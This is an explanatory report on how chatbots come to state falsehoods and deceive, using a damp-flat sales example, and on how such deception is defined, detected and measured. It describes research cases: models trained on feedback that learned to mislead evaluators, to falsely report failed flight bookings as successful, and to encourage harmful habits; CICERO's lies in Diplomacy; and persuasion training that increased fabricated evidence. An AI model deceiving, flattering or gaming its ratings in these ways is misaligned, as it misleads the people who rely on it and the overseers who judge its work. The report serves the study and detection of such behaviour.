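# Deceptive dialogue agents and the real-time correction of their false claims

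## What counts as a false or deceptive statement in a conversation

A dialogue agent, or chatbot, is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. Developers then usually train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant. People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts, news and possible purchases, and some of the answers are false. A chatbot may give a false answer because it has bad information, because it is guessing, or because it is following the instructions of a company that profits when customers believe something false. One proposed remedy is a second system that checks the chatbot's statements as they appear and warns the person or presents a counterargument.

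In this report, the speaker is the chatbot whose statements are being judged. The listener is the person it talks to or, in some experiments, a second language model. The checker is the system that judges the speaker during the conversation. A claim is a single statement that evidence can show to be true or false, and a falsehood is an untrue claim, whatever the speaker knew or wanted. Deception is harder to define, because a speaker can deceive with true statements and can state falsehoods without meaning any harm.

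### One damp flat, five answers

Suppose an estate agent puts a chatbot on its website to help sell a flat. The back bedroom has damp, and a buyer asks the chatbot whether the flat has any.

Suppose a chatbot says that a damp bedroom is dry. If it relies on a survey that recorded the walls as dry because the surveyor's meter was faulty, it has made an honest error. If the survey recorded the damp, the answer looks like a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to fool the guards by inventing a hiding place for his comrade. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A checker that compares claims with evidence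 therefore can't reliably separate lies from honest errors. It will flag the chatbot's honest error, and it will miss the lie if the bedroom has dried out since the survey.

The chatbot could also reply that the seller replastered and repainted the bedroom in March, which is true but leads the buyer to conclude that the walls are sound. Philosophers call a misleading truth of this kind a palter. Or the buyer could ask only what condition the flat is in, and the chatbot could mention only the new boiler and windows. The traditional definition of a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes is false, so neither the palter nor the omission is a lie, but both can deceive. Deceiving, unlike lying, also has to succeed. If the chatbot lies and the buyer disbelieves it because they can smell the mould, it has not deceived them.

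Finally, there may be no survey on file, and the chatbot calls the flat dry because such claims are common in sales talk. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech without regard to truth "bullshit". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on a 2024 article of the same name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, quotes his central passage, which says that a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them.

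*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this idea with a Bullshit Index. The index uses a model's internal belief *p*, the probability it places on a statement being true, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* across many statements. Suppose a chatbot's internal probabilities that four flats are dry are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two dry and the others damp, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is close to 0. The chatbot is sincere, even if its beliefs are wrong. If it reverses all four answers, *r* is about −0.99. The index is again close to 0, but the negative *r* indicates systematic lying. If it calls only the 0.9 flat and the 0.1 flat dry, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

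The index measures a pattern over many answers, so it cannot classify the one answer our buyer heard. It also cannot distinguish the most ordinary kind of dishonest salesman, who lies only about damp flats, from one who calls every flat dry without having read the surveys. Both make the same claim about every flat, so there is no correlation to compute.

### Whether deception needs intent

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Most philosophers find this too broad, since a white object under a red lamp would then deceive anyone who believed it was red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists writers on both sides of whether a person can deceive by accident. Those who think this is impossible use "mislead" for the accidental cases.

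Work on language models is split in the same way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires intent. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not require intent, and borrows from biologists who study animal signals. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits the signaller or could do so. It uses three signs to distinguish deception from error: the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the signaller, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The repainting answer would qualify if the chatbot reliably gave it for damp flats and buyers then reliably made offers. The faulty-meter answer would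 not, because buyer and chatbot share the same mistake. The definition therefore still depends on what the speaker believes, which is hardly easier to observe than intent.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, go further and study cases where a machine misleads people without motive or belief, because they habitually trust it. They gave 220 survey participants a list of types of misleading output from ChatGPT. Participants had most commonly encountered oversimplification (54%) and outdated information (42%). An outdated answer may harm the person who acts on it as much as deliberate deception would, though "deception" seems a strong word for it.

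Outcomes alone don't show whether a system is deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a system controlled by two coin flips, one deciding whether it trades on inside information and the other whether it admits to it. A quarter of the time the system trades and denies it, which looks exactly like deceit, but nothing in the mechanism favours the denial because of its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring a benefit with those that don't. For example, the chatbot might describe a hundred damp flats and a hundred dry ones. If it wrongly denies damp in 40 and wrongly reports damp in 40, it is unreliable. If the figures are 40 and 2, its errors favour the seller. Even this is not conclusive, since property listings seldom mention damp and a model that merely imitates them would err in the same direction.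 Changing what the speaker stands to gain and checking whether the falsehoods change too would give better evidence.

### Reading belief and intent from behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep intent as a condition for deception, and define both intent and belief by what an agent would have done in other circumstances. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. A speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it.

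The main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. It gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. If the target attacks whoever retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending. Every signaller therefore defends, so the target learns nothing from the defence and never attacks, because the signaller is probably strong. By the definition, the target believes the signaller is strong, because it acts as though this were true and would have attacked had it known otherwise. The signaller does not believe it is strong, because it behaves the same way whether it is strong or weak. A weak signaller defends in order to cause the target's belief, since it could have behaved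 honestly if the target had been unwilling to attack anyway. Whenever the signaller is weak, the target's belief is also false, so all three conditions for deception hold.

The same definition applies to the flat. The buyer offers the full price and would have offered less had they known of the damp, so the buyer believes the flat is dry. The chatbot would call the flat dry whatever the survey on file contained, so the chatbot does not believe it is dry. Whether the chatbot intends to influence the buyer's decision depends on how it would have answered a buyer who had already signed. If it would have mentioned the damp to that buyer, it deceives, whether by lying, paltering or staying silent. The definition excludes honest errors. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball accurately 99% of the time and makes a sincere bad call. They also exclude a submarine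 that correctly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel, so a chatbot whose accurate answer was misread by the buyer would be excluded too.

The definition requires only that the speaker not believe the claim, so a speaker who is indifferent to the truth, like the chatbot with no survey on file, can count as deceptive. In an example from the philosophical literature, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe and persuades Gertrude that it is, but the bridge is unsafe. Many people would say Michael deceived her.

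The intent condition is more fragile. An agent in the war game picks its whole policy for the game it is playing, so asking what it would otherwise have done means letting it choose again, which a deployed chatbot does not do. A tester can rewrite the chatbot's prompt so that the buyer has already signed. But if the chatbot still calls the flat dry out of habit, the test will find no intent to deceive, even if training on sales instilled the habit because it persuades buyers. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all-or-nothing is coarse.

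There is now some evidence that a model's beliefs, at least, can be inferred from its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The tasks gave the models no reason to mislead the questioner, so they leave open whether a model's behaviour would reveal its beliefs as clearly when it is selling something.

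### Playing a deceptive character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it makes little sense to literally ascribe beliefs or intentions to a dialogue agent. A language model continues text, so given a description of a character and the conversation so far, it produces what that character would plausibly say next. When the estate agent's instructions describe a keen salesman, it denies the damp because such a salesman plausibly would. The intention to deceive belongs to the salesman character and not to the system that generates him, which has no intentions.

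They still want to distinguish kinds of falsehood, and they offer behavioural tests. The first is to regenerate the answer many times. If the chatbot reports dry walls, then a leak in 2019, then a recent damp-proofing, it is making things up. If it gives the same false answer each time, it may be playing an honest character with wrong information or a dishonest one. Varying the listener can show which, because a dishonest salesman has to adjust to what each buyer knows. One tester poses as a buyer who has read the survey and another as a buyer who hasn't. If the chatbot admits the damp only to the buyer who has read about it, the character is a deceiver.

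This test is useful even if one doesn't accept the philosophy, but it would miss a salesman who tells everyone there is no damp. Shanahan and colleagues themselves admit that a user who has sent real money would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a role. They also limit their case to base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, and say that such training may blur the line between the system and its characters.

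Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models represent the false claims they make in character as true. They had models adopt historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, and read the models' internal activations with a probe, a small classifier that here estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompting a model into character changed what it said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per character raised the probe's score for the false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by the claims 62% of the time when challenged,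 compared with 14% after the lighter training. The largest increase, 0.28, came with emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The false claims in that case included denials of historical atrocities.

The role-play view seems right that a prompted character is mostly on the surface, but this is also a problem for the view. If a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, the assertion contradicts the model's own representation, and calling it a lie is no longer just a figure of speech. Work on lie detection depends on this gap between what a model represents and what it asserts. The probes may be tracking something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, and findings about old scientific errors may not apply to a property survey in a chatbot's files. Still, if the survey reports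 damp, a chatbot that an estate agent has only told to act as a salesman probably represents somewhere that the property is damp.

### Judging the falsehood and leaving the mind alone

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that regulators should enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, so that they don't have to determine what a system believes. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Honesty is hard to verify, and enforcing it encourages what they call strategic delusion, in which a system that gains from stating a falsehood comes to believe it and can then state it honestly. For example, an estate agent could put a doctored survey in a chatbot's files so that the chatbot sincerely repeats the survey's false claims.

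No one can demand that an AI system never be wrong, so Evans and colleagues propose banning negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where a current AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant. For example, a system is negligent if it says a flat has no damp when the survey records some, and presumably also if it calls the flat dry with no survey on file. It is not negligent if it repeats a survey that looks sound but relied on a faulty meter. If the estate agent doctored the survey, Evans and colleagues would hold the agent responsible for causing the system to be untruthful.

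They still use the word "lie" for AI, but redefine it as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. This definition handles the habitual salesman better than that of Ward and colleagues, because it depends on how the habit was produced and requires no intention at the moment of speaking.

The repainting answer and the silence about the bedroom both pass, which is an obvious gap. Evans and colleagues leave such cases out deliberately, because a rule against misleading people is too vague to enforce, and they suggest that listeners close the gap with follow-up questions. The buyer can ask whether a neutral third party would judge the last answer misleading, and a truthful system then has to admit that it would or decline to answer. This depends heavily on the buyer thinking to ask.

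This standard is useful to a checker because it requires only the claim and some evidence. Palters and omissions require a broader definition, in which deception means using lies, omissions or misleading truths to cause a listener to hold a false belief in the service of a goal. The goal need not have arisen in the model and may be the estate agent's.

### How experimenters measure what the listener believes

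All of this assumes that one can tell what the listener came to believe. Researchers usually measure this by asking participants to rate a claim, such as "the flat is free of damp", from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after the conversation. A move from 50 to 80 is a belief shift of +30, which makes the participant's belief more accurate only if the flat is in fact free of damp.

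Some of the 30 points may have nothing to do with what the chatbot said about damp. People's answers shift when they are asked the same question twice, and some people guess what the experimenter hopes to see. So experimenters randomly assign other participants to a control group, which might chat with the same system about parking. If the control group moves by 5 points, the conversation about damp accounts for the other 25. Each participant's starting point also matters, since someone who begins at 90 can rise by only 10.

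A rating is also only what people report, so a study is more informative if it records decisions as well. The buyer who rates the flat at 60 and then offers the full price believes it is dry in the sense of Ward and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder found that when the listener is a language model, the probability it gives when asked is a relatively good measure of the inferred belief, especially in the most capable models.

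Studies of warnings and corrections also need to measure discernment, which is the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones. If buyers rate a chatbot's true claims at 70 and its false ones at 50, their discernment is 20. A warning that lowers these ratings to 50 and 30 cuts belief in false claims by 20 points but leaves discernment at 20, because the buyers have become more sceptical of true and false claims alike. A warning that lowers the ratings to 68 and 30 cuts belief in false claims by the same amount but raises discernment to 38. If a study reports only the fall in belief in false claims, readers cannot tell these two warnings apart.

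The difference grows when most of the speaker's claims are true. With nine true claims for every false one, the buyers' ratings are initially 32 points from the truth on average, and blanket scepticism raises this to 48. The selective warning barely changes the average, from 32 to 31.8, because only one claim in ten was false. The warning is still useful to the buyer if that claim was the one about the damp. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes belief misalignment as a measure of deception. This measure likewise concerns the listener's distance from the truth, over a dialogue.

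## How a conversational system comes to state falsehoods

There are at least five ways the estate agent's chatbot could end up telling a buyer that a damp flat is dry. A programmer could write the false answer by hand. The estate agent could instruct a language model to hide the damp, or just to sell the flat. A developer could train the model to win people over, or train it on games in which players profit by misleading each other. Or the model might lack information about the damp and guess. The buyer gets the same answer each time, but a checker with some access to the system may find quite different evidence in each case.

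### Lies written by hand

In the 2000s the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built virtual characters with which people could practise interviewing and negotiating. Because practising on a suspect who never lies is of little use, the designers made many of the characters deceptive. Traum, in *Non-Cooperative and Deceptive Virtual Agents* (2012), describes several generations of these characters. In the simplest, the scenario writer put the false answers directly into the script. The character had no way to distinguish them from true ones, so the deception came entirely from the writer.

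A later design gave each character three sets of answers and a few variables that tracked the conversation, such as respect, social bonding and fear. These variables set the character's level of compliance. A compliant character answered questions but volunteered nothing, a reticent one evaded sensitive questions, and an adversarial one gave false answers. A trainee could change the level by showing empathy, threatening or bargaining. Because the level applied to every topic, an adversarial character lied whenever it had a false answer available. The next version let authors attach conditions to individual facts, so a character could lie about a suspect's whereabouts, for example, until the trainee offered something in return.

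Hiding a fact also requires hiding the facts that give it away, and Traum's group automated this too. The author marked one fact as secret, and a handful of rules extended the secrecy to related concepts, such as any task that had the secret as a precondition. Eight people judged which of 76 concepts would reveal the secret. A majority agreed with the rules on 74 of them, and the group split evenly on the other two.

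A checker can easily identify a dialogue system's lies if it can read files in which the author has listed them, but language models have no such list.

### Instructions and hidden objectives

A company that deploys a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and the user normally doesn't see. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The company can use it to tell the model to lie, or to give an advice agent a hidden objective such as steering customers towards one product. An ordinary goal is often enough to lead the model to state falsehoods.

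Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder received the client's requirements and a private profile of its own real abilities, costs and timelines, and its only goal was to be chosen. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who also saw the private profiles. When the instructions did not mention deception, the goal still led bidders to state falsehoods, and the auditor found at least one in 84 to 94% of single-round sessions, depending on the model. Allowing deception raised the range only slightly, to 90 to 98%.

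These rates probably overstate how often a model would lie in calmer conditions. Bids are typically boastful, and one language model judged all of them, although Ying and colleagues report that its judgements agreed well with human annotators'. The falsehoods were not very effective, since no model won more than 12% of these sessions.

That changed when the agents could learn from experience by reviewing each finished session and rewriting their own instructions. With deception allowed, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and told more falsehoods than before. The whole change was in these instructions, which an inspector could read. But the inspector might not find a plain admission of deception there, because Ying and colleagues also saw agents justify or deny their deceptive tactics.

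### Training on approval, sales and votes

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, a person or program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures whether the listener was convinced, an answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that the listener can detect it.

Suppose the model scores 1 when a buyer makes an offer and 0 otherwise. For a damp flat, an honest answer brings an offer 20% of the time. A false answer brings one 60% of the time if the buyer doesn't catch it, and never if the buyer does. If buyers catch a fraction *q* of false answers, a false answer scores 0.6(1 − *q*) on average and an honest one scores 0.2. Training therefore favours false answers when buyers catch fewer than two thirds of them. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows,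 so the pressure is the same whether the model has the survey on file or is making things up.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call the underlying mistake misspecification, a gap between what a designer intends and what the designer implements. Their warning that it could lead to deceptive language without anyone wanting it was mostly a prediction at the time.

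In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train on approval, developers collect human judgements, build an automatic score that imitates them, and train the model to raise that score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training barely improved how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their output more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

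The models had become better at the things evaluators check. The question-answering model made its invented evidence more convincing and stopped contradicting itself mid-argument. The programming model was scored on the two simplest tests for each problem, and the evaluators judged programs in roughly the same way. It learned to write tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues scored models on true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from the scoring rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

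A user's thumbs-up may be easier to exploit than a paid evaluator's judgement, because the model can adapt its answer to the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by a language model. In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had not yet tried, or to suggest that the weather in New York made the trip not worthwhile. Because the users were simulated and the researchers partly designed their reactions, the study shows the effect of training on exploitable feedback, but not how much real feedback is exploitable.

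El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, moved the question to markets. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated readers chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one variant, also on the readers' comments. GPT-4o judged how often the messages misrepresented their source material. These are the rates for the variant with comments:

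| Falsehoods counted by the judge | Qwen3 8B, before and after | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's abstract reports that Qwen produced 188.6% more disinformation in the social media task after training, which is accurate but sounds worse than a rise of three percentage points. The same training reduced Llama's disinformation. Qwen's trained sales pitches beat the untrained ones only about 50.5% of the time, so its extra misrepresentation gave it almost no advantage. Llama's trained pitches did better, and people shown pairs of its product descriptions preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

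Stronger pressure has much larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They trained a model to play the prosecutor, rewarding it almost entirely for raising the probability of conviction stated by a second model, which played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence outside it counted as fabricated. With a juror who started at 10%, a 4-billion-parameter model raised the probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training, including one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house.

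Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 of these conversations to see which tactics went with larger belief shifts, allowing for differences between cases and set-ups. False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts, but so was logical argument. It is therefore a slight overstatement to say that training for persuasion teaches models to lie. The reward does not depend on whether claims are true, so the model learns whatever works and is easy to find. Adding a penalty for fabrication and other manipulative tactics more than halved their use, but made the model considerably less persuasive.

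All four experiments trained fairly small models on one narrow goal each. Commercial developers train on many goals, some of which reward accuracy, so it is hard to infer the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot from these figures. The direction of the effect is more certain, and it applies equally to a model trained for political persuasion.

### Games that reward misleading others

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. No promise is binding, and most players eventually betray someone. In 2022 Meta entered a system called CICERO in an online league, where it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by CICERO's makers Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes the system as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

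CICERO's planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose a good move for CICERO. A language model trained on human games then wrote a message to fit that move and the move desired from the recipient. To teach the model this link, the researchers labelled each training message with the moves it implied, using a predictor trained only on turns where players seemed truthful. CICERO recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest plan at the end of the turn. Filters removed many messages that contradicted the plan. Another filter removed messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as those telling a neighbour about a coming attack. CICERO was therefore designed to conceal information, even though its designers wanted its statements about moves to be true.

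Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game records in their survey *AI Deception*, which predates the survey of the same name by Chen and colleagues, and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, a technical fault silenced CICERO for ten minutes, and it afterwards said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

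Changes of plan can excuse some of CICERO's broken promises, since a promise can match the plan when CICERO makes it and not an hour later. They can't excuse the North Sea case, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise. The design suggests why the system let such messages through. The plan specified moves on the board, and a conditional promise of protection is only loosely tied to any move, while the claim about a girlfriend has no connection to the board. That claim looks like an imitation of what human players say when they have been away, which would make it closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to a calculated lie, though it still deceived the person who read it.

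In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between CICERO and people and compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of those to each other. Only about half of the cases flagged by the automatic detector were real, and it could not detect false promises of alliance. Even so, the results support Bakhtin and colleagues' word "largely" better than "expert liar". Park and colleagues are right, though, that the efforts to make CICERO honest did not stop it from deceiving people.

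General-purpose models without CICERO's planning module seem less reliable. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are shares of promises, not messages, so they can't be compared directly with CICERO's. They also include failures to act, which may often be due to incompetence.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to win such games makes it a better liar. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model to win three games in which some players hide their role. When the model played on the hidden side, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 52% to 74% against the opponent it had trained with, but left it at 37.5% against an unfamiliar one. When it played on the side that has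 to find the hidden player, its gains carried over to the new opponent. The trained model also shared information more openly and checked other players' claims against public evidence. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach a model to play such games, because it is hard to tell from the final result which remarks helped.

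Models that do deceive in these games may not need outright lies. Milkowski (2026) found in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that impostors mostly equivocated across 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. They equivocated more under social pressure, and it rarely helped them win. A checker that looks only for false claims would have flagged little of what they said.

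### Guessing

Finally, a conversational system can state falsehoods even when no one benefits from them. A language model trained to predict text learns the form of an answer more easily than its content, and it can generate an answer of the right form as easily as "I don't know". If asked when a little-known building was finished, it can give a year in the right century even if its training text never gave the date.

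Later training can make this worse. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should be more than 50% sure before answering, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Developers who train or select models on tests without a penalty therefore favour models that guess. Human raters can have the same effect if they prefer a confident answer and can't tell that it is wrong.

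Leading models differ widely in how much they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort. Still, such a wide gap between contemporary models suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices.

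The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers. One that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives about seven. A user would do slightly better with the first model, but its responses to the ten questions it can't answer correctly deserve much less trust than the second model's responses to its 60.

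### What a checker could find behind the claim

Instructed lies seem the most promising case for a checker that can read the speaker's internal states. The prompt is evidence, if the operator will share it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompted character hardly changes what a model represents as true, which suggests that the model's activations will often contradict its words.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this reasoning shows the decision to deceive. *The Point of No Return* (2026) placed models in five situations where deception would be advantageous but no one asked for it, such as selling a car with known defects that the buyer asks about. The researchers looked for the point in the reasoning at which a model became committed to deceiving. If there is such a point, a checker could in principle step in before the buyer hears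 anything. But models may also deceive without deliberating. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied leading models that broke public promises for their own gain and concluded that most of this was unreflective pursuit of the payoff. Its evidence also came from written reasoning, so it would miss any calculation the models did not write down.

Models that learn to mislead through training on approval seem to show fainter internal signs of it than models trained to mislead on purpose. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, scores 99.3% on a scale where chance is 50%. On their own models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than chance. The probe may have been too simple, or the models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, in which case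 no lie detector could have helped.

Wei and colleagues' results lend some support to the second explanation. They asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had fabricated were true. As training progressed, the models accepted the same fabrications as fact more often, and they did even worse when asked during the trial. But teaching the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely changed how many manipulative tactics they used. A trained persuader may fabricate without recognising it, or it may recognise the fabrication and state it anyway. A lie detector needs a contradiction between what the model says and what it recognises as true, which would be present only in the latter case.

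Written reasoning is unreliable here too. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on user ratings reason privately before it replied to people who had harmful plans. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified encouraging these people by saying it was for their own good.

Guesses are easier to expose from outside the system, by regenerating the answer to see whether it changes, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest. If a guess stays the same every time, exposing it requires independent evidence, as does exposing a sincere error.

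Comparing claims with evidence works however the claims arose, but only if the speaker makes a claim. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. In their simulated therapy sessions, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users who would reward it for this, and it behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A checker that samples a few ordinary conversations would probably miss this behaviour too, so it has to run during the conversation with the vulnerable user.

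## Measuring deception over a whole dialogue and training it down

To tell whether training has made a speaker more honest, researchers need a score for its dishonesty. The simplest method is to check each statement separately and count the false ones, but a speaker can mislead someone over several turns without saying anything false.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a customer choosing a laptop. The laptop is heavy, with a short battery life and no touchscreen. The support agent replies that it fits easily into a backpack, that most users get through the workday with "moderate use", and that the screen is a "responsive panel". When the customer asks if that means a touchscreen, the agent praises the "streamlined interface". By the end, the customer is wrong about three of the laptop's five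 features, but a language model that judged each reply found nothing deceptive.

Telling the judge the speaker's goal helps it detect deception. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a language model as a detector of deception and found that it could not recognise evasive non-answers as deceptive unless it was given the goal they served. Including the goal raised its score from 0.926 to 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a buyer talking to an estate agent's chatbot, or an outside checker, can only guess at the chatbot's instructions.

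### Scoring the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues instead studied how deception affects the listener. They had language models talk to each other in four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, and a charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus. In the fourth task, two players divide up books, hats and balls that they value differently, and neither knows the other's values. In the first three tasks, the speaker knows five facts, such as whether the house has a garage, and can state, misstate or leave out each one. Nothing in the listener's instructions suggests that the speaker might deceive it.

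The researchers generated about 24,000 dialogues and compared five ways of scoring them. They also had 20 people rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues from 1 to 5, and correlated each score with these ratings:

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's utterances that a judge model considers deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the utterances, rated 1 to 5 by a judge model | 0.58 |
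| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that give false information | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move per utterance, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How far the listener's beliefs move away from the truth per utterance | 0.79 |

Belief misalignment is their own proposal. The formula is

*M* = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

Here φ (phi) is the list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The list *b*₀ gives the listener's belief in each fact before the speaker's first utterance, and *b*ₙ gives those beliefs after all *n* of the speaker's utterances. The double bars denote the sum of the gaps between truth and belief across all the facts. *M* is positive if the listener ends further from the truth than they started, and negative if they end closer. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue.

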